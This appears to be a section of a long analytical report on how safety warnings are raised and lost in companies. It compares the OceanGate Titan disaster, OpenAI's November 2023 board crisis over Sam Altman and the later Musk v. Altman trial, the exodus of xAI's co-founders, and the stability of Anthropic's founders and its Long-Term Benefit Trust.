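The U.S. Coast Guard called the deaths preventable and named OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice as the primary cause. It also listed the company's workplace among the main causal factors, because OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. In *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (NTSB, 2025), the National Transportation Safety Board also found the engineering process inadequate. The two agencies ran separate inquiries but gathered evidence together, so their findings are not fully independent.

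OceanGate had six directors, who met regularly, but Rush controlled most of what they learned. The Marine Board described them as figureheads who lent the company credibility. OceanGate had advertised one director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, as an expert on regulation, but he told investigators that he had repeatedly told Rush he had no such expertise. He could not recall any director objecting to a plan, and he still called Rush "a hero". According to a former director of engineering, another board member was responsible for the monitoring system's hardware, which would have left him overseeing his own work.

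This account may understate the directors' responsibility. If Rush was truthful when he told Nissen that two directors blamed Nissen for the cracked hull, those directors knew the hull had failed and still left Rush in charge. That evidence is second-hand, and Rush had a reason to put the blame on others. But the company's bylaws gave the directors authority over its affairs, so they failed at least partly because they were unwilling to act.

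Regulators also left gaps. Federal rules already required a certificate for a submersible carrying paying passengers, but OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and presented its trips as research. Titan was not registered in any country and dived in international waters. The main treaty on passenger ships applies only to vessels with more than 12 passengers, and the international guidelines for submersibles are voluntary. The Coast Guard had few people who understood submersibles. Investigators recommended that any submersible with an American builder, owner or operator meet a recognised classification society's standards if it carries anyone except its owner. The recommendations then went to the head of the Coast Guard for a decision, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

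Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators said Rush would probably have faced criminal charges had he lived. The Marine Board itself said, more cautiously, that it would have recommended sending the case to the Justice Department, which would have decided whether to prosecute. Investigators found no misconduct or incompetence by Coast Guard staff that contributed to the deaths, though they were judging their own service.

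### How far the case resembles frontier AI

Titan resembles a frontier AI model more closely than FTX does. Its makers used a new technology with no long record of safe use, and they ran most of the safety tests themselves. Outside certification was in practice optional. AI developers likewise decide, in most respects, which outsiders may test a model and whether a bad result will delay its release. Their safety staff may also need to stop the same leader who controls their jobs. The harm can also be permanent, as the deaths aboard Titan were, whereas FTX's customers got money back through bankruptcy court.

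Engineers understood the hazard to Titan much better than anyone understands the hazards of an advanced AI model. They could calculate the pressure at any depth, including the roughly 4,930 pounds per square inch at the point of implosion, about 335 times the air pressure at sea level. They could put a hull in a chamber, squeeze it repeatedly until it broke, and limit dives to pressures well below the one that broke it. AI researchers have no equivalent figure. They cannot list every request a model will receive, and good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use. Two competent people at an AI developer can therefore disagree honestly about a danger when no available test would settle the disagreement, and the safety critic may be the one who is wrong. That makes Rush easier to blame than an AI executive who overrules a colleague. It also makes it harder for AI developers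 to write rules like those a classification society applies.

OceanGate was also tiny, with little more than 30 employees at its height, and dependent on one vessel. A single departure could leave it without any engineer who had the standing to object. At a large AI developer, many people may see the same worrying test result, and investors and journalists pay far more attention. But a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy, so it could affect far more people than the five Titan carried at a time.

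Titan's passengers had also signed waivers that mentioned death and repeatedly called the vessel experimental. Their consent was weaker than it looks, because OceanGate had exaggerated the hull's testing and went through the terms with them only after they had paid and travelled to the port. But they did at least know they were going to the bottom of the Atlantic, whereas an AI system can harm people who have never used it and were never asked to accept the risk.

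## OpenAI: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, whereas OceanGate's directors never used their authority to stop Stockton Rush. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. On paper, Altman was much easier to remove than Adam Neumann or Travis Kalanick, because he had neither supervoting shares like Neumann's nor a contract like the one that let Kalanick fill seats on Uber's board.

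Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The witnesses were under oath, but nearly all had something to gain or lose. Altman was defending his job, and Elon Musk, who sued him, controls a competing AI developer. Two of Altman's main critics, the former technology chief Mira Murati and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, now run their own AI companies. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified in 2025, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

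### The dispute over control in 2017 and 2018

In its first years OpenAI depended heavily on Musk's donations. In 2017 its software beat leading players at the video game Dota 2, and the founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. They spent August and September arguing about how to raise the money.

Altman testified that Musk was happy to set up a for-profit company but wanted most of the shares and control of it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk said his control would be temporary, and Altman did not believe him. Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever also found Musk's push for a controlling stake "aggressive".

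Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had doubts about Altman too. In a message that Musk's lawyer showed the jury, they told Altman they had not trusted his judgments during the negotiations. They asked him whether his main motivation was truly to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area. Altman said in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

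Musk left the board in February 2018, citing a possible conflict with AI work at Tesla. Altman said Musk had already stopped his $5m quarterly donations because he did not get his way. This account helps OpenAI, which argued in its defence that Musk sued out of frustration at losing control. But Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, also testified that the founders never agreed on any plan. She called the outcome a "weird halfway breakup", according to Local News Matters (2026).

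The remaining founders set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit, and Microsoft eventually invested $13bn in it. The founders had prevented any one person from controlling OpenAI through shares, so the nonprofit's directors answered to no shareholders. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any director without notice or a formal meeting.

### What directors say they were not told

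OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board the year before, testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis, also a director then, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told it, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Her agreement with Toner carries some weight because the two came from different camps, though Zilis now works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies.

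Toner's other complaints were about safety checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board to examine potentially risky models before release. Toner said she learned that Microsoft had released a version of an OpenAI model without the safety board's approval. She also said that when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, Altman told the directors that the model did not need a review. She testified that she had grown "used to the board not being informed about things".

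According to Futurism, Murati said that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She also complained that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". In her view he was "creating chaos", setting executives against each other and undermining her in her job. She had put some of this in writing before the dismissal, in a review of Altman's management that later reached the board.

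### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever assembled these complaints into a 52-page memo, which he described in sworn testimony in October 2025 (excerpts published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He sent it to the three directors who did not work at OpenAI: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent a second, similar memo about Brockman.

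Ilya Sutskever sent his memo to the directors in an email that disappeared after reading, because he worried about leaks. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". Whether or not he was right about Altman, this secrecy meant that nobody asked Altman for his side before the directors made up their minds.

The memo was long but relied heavily on secondhand information. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever's claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs also came from her, and he did not check them with anyone else. He accused Altman of lying about the general counsel's view of the safety board, but had not spoken to the general counsel. By 2025 he no longer claimed to know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had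 learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Some of what Sutskever called lying is open to interpretation. In one episode, Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager might do that to deceive them or to avoid disappointing either of them. Either would damage their trust in him, but only the first is clearly dishonest.

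Sutskever had considered seeking Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members, and the four who later dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. Then Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd left for separate reasons, which reduced the board to six and made four votes enough.

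Reports of Sutskever's preparation differ slightly. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had gathered evidence for about a year. In his earlier testimony, he said he collected the screenshots after the outside directors asked for them.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. Altman told her he was concerned because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, his critics would have had only three of the board's six votes and lost their majority. The directors may have hurried partly for that reason, though Sutskever gave a different one.

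### Five days in November

- **Friday 17 November:** Around noon in San Francisco, Altman learned on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The directors announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.
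- **Saturday 18 November:** In a message to staff, OpenAI's management said that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance". Investors, including Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital, pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign but missed a deadline to do so.
- **Sunday 19 November:** Altman and Brockman went to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.
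- **Monday 20 November:** Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.
- **Tuesday 21 November:** Late in the evening, by which time it was already the 22nd on the east coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

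Published counts of the letter's signatures vary because employees kept signing. Early reports on Monday gave about 500, and a later count was 745 out of 770 employees, or 97%. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote on Monday morning that the two men "now work for Microsoft", but neither ever started there.

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had proposed the merger, and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said that Anthropic's leaders were excited on a call that weekend but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended quickly. He recalled that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were more supportive. The press reported at the time that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had turned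 down an approach from OpenAI's board.

### Why a board with full legal power lost

Four directors remained after the board removed Altman and Brockman, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority. They could lawfully have kept Altman out for as long as they liked, but they could not make anyone work for OpenAI or supply it with money and computers.

Microsoft gave OpenAI's staff somewhere else to work. Nadella testified that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman and stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reports. Employees who threaten to resign usually risk their income and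 may never work together again. Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's staff leave as a group, which made their threat to resign believable.

The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86bn and would have let employees sell some of their shares, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Toner later said that many employees had also feared retaliation if they did not support him. Few signatories can have seen Sutskever's memo, so most had only the board's vague public statement to go on. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people thought Altman was honest.

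The directors had prepared poorly for the reaction to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, had no warning of the decision. Nadella told the jury that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards, and described the episode as "amateur city". *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella said "Surprises are bad" and was already asking for changes to OpenAI's governance on the Monday after the dismissal.

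The directors might still have won if they had been willing to let the company collapse. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would contradict its mission, Toner answered, according to Sutskever, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer follows from OpenAI's nonprofit structure. The organization existed to benefit humanity, and a board that will never accept the loss of its company must give in to anyone able to destroy it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme cases in which Toner would be right, but this was "definitely" not one of them. He told the jury that he backed Altman's return to save the company.

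His position was reasonable on the evidence he had. The directors were not alleging that Altman was about to release something catastrophic. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft under Altman, without a nonprofit board overseeing them, and the public would have been very little safer.

Altman's terms for returning decided what kind of board came next. He testified that he felt he was running "back into the burning building", and that he would return only if the old directors left and a "stable" board that "would work with me" took over. A chief executive can reasonably ask for a functioning board, but Altman was under scrutiny and was setting conditions for the people who would scrutinise him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those who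 left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal, Altman agreed to an investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back. Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

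The two findings are compatible, but they settle less than either side has claimed. A board can dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason, but only extremely serious conduct would oblige it to do so. A chief executive could mislead directors several times without meeting that standard. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

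OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind these conclusions, and a full account of it may not exist. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that WilmerHale had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman said the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed his account.

Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Still, a review whose evidence stays private works only if the public trusts the people who commissioned it, and both men got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back. Uber had at least published its lawyers' recommendations in 2017, so outsiders could see what the lawyers thought was wrong.

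### Exit agreements that forbade criticism

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. People who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. For many employees that equity was worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement also barred those who signed it from revealing that it existed.

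Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that let OpenAI cancel equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Altman could have signed without reading every clause, so his denial could be true. Some former employees think it is false. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the court to consider their views in Musk's lawsuit, and one accused Altman of lying directly to staff about how much he knew. No court has ruled on that accusation.

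These terms matter more than the executives' quarrels to the question of how warnings were lost. They gave employees a financial reason to keep quiet even after leaving, in addition to any fear of a leader. Susan Fowler's account of her time at Uber reached the company's directors because she published it after she left. An OpenAI engineer who did the same could have lost a great deal of money. The terms were in use before the 2023 crisis, so the directors and investors of that period may have heard less from former employees than they should have.

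### *Musk v. Altman* and the New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz published their investigation three weeks before the trial. They drew on memos by Sutskever, Amodei and others, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They reported that the file Sutskever and colleagues compiled was about 70 pages long. The memo shown to Sutskever under oath was 52 pages, perhaps because the file includes other documents such as the memo on Brockman. The investigation added detail and new witnesses, but it overlapped heavily with what Sutskever had already described, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

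In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted both men removed and wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150bn to OpenAI's charitable arm. Altman's honesty mattered because the jury had to decide whom to believe about the company's early promises, so Musk's lawyers called on the people who had dismissed Altman or complained about him.

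McCauley testified by video that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said other staff copied his dishonesty, which she called a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Toner said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

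Asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first replied that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", then said "I do not think so" when the lawyer pressed him, according to DW. He attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the legal deadline. The jurors therefore did not need to decide whether his accusations were true, so neither Altman's supporters nor his critics can use the verdict as evidence about his honesty. Even a verdict on the substance of the case would have concerned promises about the charity, rather than what Altman told his directors in 2023.

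### Did Altman's appetite for risk cause the crisis?

There is some evidence that Altman took risks his directors disliked. Zilis called a proposal for OpenAI to buy large amounts of power from Helion Energy a "major bet on a speculative technology". Helion was trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion and had not shown that it could do so at scale. Altman owned about a third of the company, but he and Brockman disclosed their interests and did not vote, so Zilis was complaining mostly about the size and strangeness of the bet. ChatGPT's launch was also a gamble, and it succeeded beyond expectations.

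But none of the four directors has explained the dismissal mainly in those terms. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and the WilmerHale summary says the same. Unlike the crises at OceanGate and FTX, this one did not begin with an accident or large loss. OpenAI was growing very fast and was about to sell shares at a record price. If Altman had taken the same risks but told the directors about each one in advance, they would probably have argued with him but kept him.

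Risk still mattered indirectly, because the directors had to decide how much danger OpenAI should accept on the public's behalf, and they could not do that if they learned of a launch after the public did. McCauley said she worried about oversight because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

### Was he candid with the directors?

The complaints about candour fit the board's decision much better. They appear in its original statement, in the testimony of two directors and in Sutskever's memo, so the directors did not invent the reason afterwards. The best-supported complaint is that the directors did not know ChatGPT was coming. Two people who were on the board at the time described this without relying on Murati's account.

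Even this doesn't show that Altman intended to deceive. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people in the company expected it to attract much attention, so he may have thought it too minor to mention. GPT-4 Turbo is harder to explain this way, because Toner said Altman gave the directors an assurance about safety review rather than staying silent. If she is right, and Murati is right that he misreported the lawyers' view to her, he gave both the directors and Murati wrong information about safety procedures. However, outsiders have not seen the general counsel's own account, and Altman denies misleading anyone.

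If these misunderstandings were innocent, some should have brought Altman more scrutiny than he needed, but the ones his critics describe all seem to have brought him less. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because critics who were collecting screenshots for his dismissal had no reason to save examples of him telling the directors too much.

Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, argued that intention is not the main issue. He told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and falsely says that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its version of events was true. Still, directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them have good grounds to replace him, whether he is dishonest or careless.

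### Did the board's inexperience decide the outcome?

Sutskever said the directors' process was "rushed" because they were "inexperienced" in board matters. In his memo he had suggested several people they might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them and could not recall discussing it with the other directors. MacLellan (2023), writing before Altman's return, compared the board unfavourably with directors who manage such changes quietly.

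By acting in haste, the directors lost the chance to turn second-hand complaints into evidence they could show to staff and to Microsoft. They could have hired lawyers to interview the named witnesses, found a permanent successor, and published two or three examples they were sure of. Telling more people about the plan would have made a leak more likely, and Altman might then have rallied his allies before the vote, but surprise helped the directors very little because he rallied them in three days anyway.

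But better preparation might not have been enough. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, yet she testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive. After the dismissal she pressed the directors to justify it more fully and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the person who knew the complaints best did not think they warranted his removal, a longer public statement would probably have failed to persuade hundreds of employees with money at stake. Inexperience explains why the directors lost so quickly but not why they acted. A more experienced board might also have lost, or might not have tried to remove him.

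Strained relations delayed warnings even within the board. Sutskever was a director, with a vote and access to every other director, throughout the year in which he was thinking about Altman's removal. Yet Toner recalled that the decision started only when he approached her with his concerns in 2023. He had waited because he thought too many of his fellow directors were Altman's friends.

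## xAI and Anthropic: founder departures compared

Sutskever could wait for a more favourable board because he sat on it. Colleagues without a board vote who lose faith in a leader must put up with him, argue or leave. By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at the AI developer xAI had left. Anthropic's seven founders had left OpenAI, but in late November 2026 they all still held senior posts at Anthropic.

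### Eleven exits from xAI

Musk recruited his xAI co-founders in 2023, mostly from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six had left by 11 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*) and nine by 16 March (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The last two reportedly left within the next fortnight (The Next Web, 2026, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*).

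| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Research | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Research | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning team | 9 February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | 10 February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard, an AI agent for office work | Between 11 February and 16 March 2026 |
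| Zihang Dai | Research | Between 11 February and 16 March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | 12 March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining, the first stage of building a model | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 |

Four people left in the company's first two and a half years, and then seven more left in less than seven weeks. Those who publicly explained why they left were polite. Kosic moved to OpenAI, Babuschkin started a venture capital firm and Yang cited his health. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay on good terms with his former colleagues.

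Press accounts describe more conflict. The Next Web reported that Ba resigned amid tension over demands for better models. Nolan described disputes about the pace of work and cited a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated with xAI's "companion" chatbots. xAI did not answer her request for comment. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but a cordial farewell is weak evidence against them because a researcher gains little by publicly insulting a former employer.

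Musk has given two explanations for the departures. At a staff meeting in February, he said some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones, and he presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation. On 12 March, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Zhang announced his departure the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

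The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the founders had been good at the early stage, Musk would not have needed to start again. He was also in charge throughout, so his criticism applies to his own decisions as much as to theirs. He came close to admitting this when he apologised to talented applicants whom xAI had turned down over the years.

### The sale to SpaceX

On 2 February 2026, a week before Wu left, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250bn and SpaceX at $1tn. Musk said he wanted to put data centres in orbit. Sceptics noted that the merger also gave xAI a way to pay for its chips and electricity.

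The timing suggests that the merger prompted some of the exits. Researchers who had joined a start-up now worked for a division of a rocket company, and those who owned their xAI shares outright could leave and still profit when SpaceX listed. But four co-founders had left before the deal, and the merger was Musk's own decision, so he remains part of the explanation even for the exits it prompted.

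Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, which Quiroz-Gutierrez called xAI's biggest AI project, and the project then reportedly went on hold. xAI's finance chief left in April. By early May, Michael Nicolls, a senior vice-president at SpaceX, was running xAI, according to an organisation chart by The Information.

Tesla shareholders are suing Musk over the $2bn that Tesla invested in xAI in January, arguing that he steered their money into his private venture. Two months later, he conceded that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. That made the shareholders' case easier to argue, but a bad investment is not by itself a breach of duty.

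xAI was also in trouble with governments. Late in 2025 users flooded X, the social network that had merged with xAI that March, with sexual images of people who had not consented to them. They had made the images with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and some allegedly showed children. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened a formal investigation in January 2026. After some delay xAI said it had changed Grok to block such images.

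In these reports, neither Ba, who was responsible for safety, nor the other departing founders said they had warned Musk about the images and been ignored. The reports therefore don't establish a link between this episode and the exits. The pressure that changed Grok came from outside the company.

### Who can overrule Musk

Fund overseers pointed out in a letter described by Fortune (2026) that Musk can be removed as SpaceX's chief executive and chairman only if he votes for it himself. Just before the company listed in June, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he would also be its technology chief.

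*SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reported that SpaceX's board does not need a majority of independent directors. Only its audit committee must be made up entirely of independent directors. The company may still appoint more, as Meta has done under the same exemption. Independent directors could question Musk and publish their disagreement, but he could vote them out at the next election.

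In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that Musk's extra votes last indefinitely unless he transfers the shares (CII, 2026). The council wants companies to end such rights within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

The directors have also given Musk an incentive to take very large risks. Some of his stock awards depend on goals such as a permanent colony of a million people on Mars, or a market value of up to $7.5tn. These awards pay nothing for moderate success and cost him nothing extra if a risk fails. However, he could lose a great deal on the SpaceX shares he already owns, which limits the incentive.

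### Why nobody fought him

After the merger, no group at xAI could have dismissed Musk the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, and probably none could have before it. A co-founder who opposed Musk was therefore almost sure to lose.

By contrast, leaving was easy and could be lucrative. The Next Web reported that Meta had offered leading AI researchers pay packages worth up to $300m over four years. It argued that Musk's management style works in rocket and car engineering but not in a field where the best people have many alternatives. That is plausible, though the article doesn't compare how often engineers and AI researchers quit his companies.

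xAI's co-founders might have done better by threatening to leave together. That threat worked at OpenAI in 2023, but OpenAI's directors could be persuaded to resign, whereas at xAI Musk would have had to give way. His co-founders also left over nearly two years, and each exit left those who stayed with one fewer possible ally.

Strained relations can be just as bad at a company with no boardroom fight. Musk's control of xAI probably turned a dispute over who should run it into a series of resignations. This is an inference from the founders' incentives, because they have not publicly described choosing to resign instead of contesting control. It is debatable whether the result was a sudden organisational crisis. Seven founders left within weeks and a major project stalled, but Musk's position was never in doubt and SpaceX went ahead with its listing.

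### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic also began with departures from another company, OpenAI. Mint's *Who are Anthropic’s seven founders who became multibillionaires* reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with six colleagues in December 2020 after disagreements over the risks of AI. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) notes that one of the seven, the physicist Jared Kaplan, had worked for OpenAI only as a research consultant.

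*‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Amodei said that the group shared two beliefs after working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. They thought that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that more computing power was not enough without work on safety.

Asked on a podcast about Amodei, Musk, Sutskever and Mira Murati, Altman gave a general explanation for the splits at OpenAI. He said many people trust only themselves to build AI because the stakes are so high. According to Infobae, he agreed that doubts about a rival's methods and fear of that rival's power go together. He didn't say which of the four he meant.

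Amodei and Altman both have an interest in a dignified version of events. Amodei's account makes Anthropic look principled, and Altman's shifts attention from his conduct to his critics' psychology. The Amodei memos that the New Yorker drew on in 2026 suggest that distrust of Altman contributed to the quarrel. Still, in both accounts the quarrel was about who should control a dangerous technology, so it was more than a clash of personalities.

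### Why all seven have stayed

The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* describes the founders' jobs shortly after the company went public in November 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company. Kaplan heads science, Tom Brown computing, Jack Clark public benefit work and Chris Olah research into how models work internally. Sam McCandlish is chief architect. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) adds that people often call Benjamin Mann a co-founder, but he is not among the seven who share the founders' votes.

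Such a record is unlikely to be due to chance. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of leaving each year, the probability that all seven would stay for five years would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. But founders do not decide independently. A quarrel can drive out several at once, as at xAI, and friends may all stay for one another's sake.

The two groups also formed differently. Musk picked his co-founders from several employers, while Anthropic's co-founders chose one another after working together at OpenAI and already agreed about safety, the issue that divided them from the company. People who disagreed with Amodei about safety in 2020 could have stayed at OpenAI. That selection may explain more of Anthropic's stability than Amodei's management does.

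Ownership also gives Anthropic's seven founders reasons to stay. According to figures in Financial Express, the largest founder's stake is only 1.6% bigger than the smallest, so none of them has much reason to resent another's share. Together they hold 50.1% of the vote. Any four of them can decide how to cast it, and a founder who leaves gives up a say in that decision. Mint reports that the Wall Street Journal expected each stake to be worth about $18bn after the listing, which is about 60 times what a founder would get from a rival offering $300m.

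Anthropic's founders agree about the risks they take, but those risks are very large, so a small appetite for risk cannot explain why they have stayed. According to Mowshowitz, the company has promised to spend roughly $800bn on computing power and had about $131bn on hand. It also warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential dangers to humanity. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, on the theory that it will otherwise lose to its competitors.

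### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders also tried to create a body that could overrule them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In explaining the trust, Anthropic argued that its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability. Its trustees own no stake in the company, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

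The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace them with people who would.

A vacancy can undo that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that by 7 October the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, a director who resigned in May 2026. His departure left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not outvote the others on ordinary business. Dario Amodei presumably could not have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal.

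Since the trust began, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders has been able to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers, who called it a "modest experiment" in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), included this power as a failsafe and set the required majority to grow over time. loops could not find the power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. Outsiders therefore could not tell before the listing how secure the trustees were.

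The listing gave the founders extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that they had never held any before. They wanted protection from outside shareholders, who might press for quick profits at the expense of safety. That fear is sensible, but the founders' votes, combined with those of employees, may also defeat the trust. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust and the founders could differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

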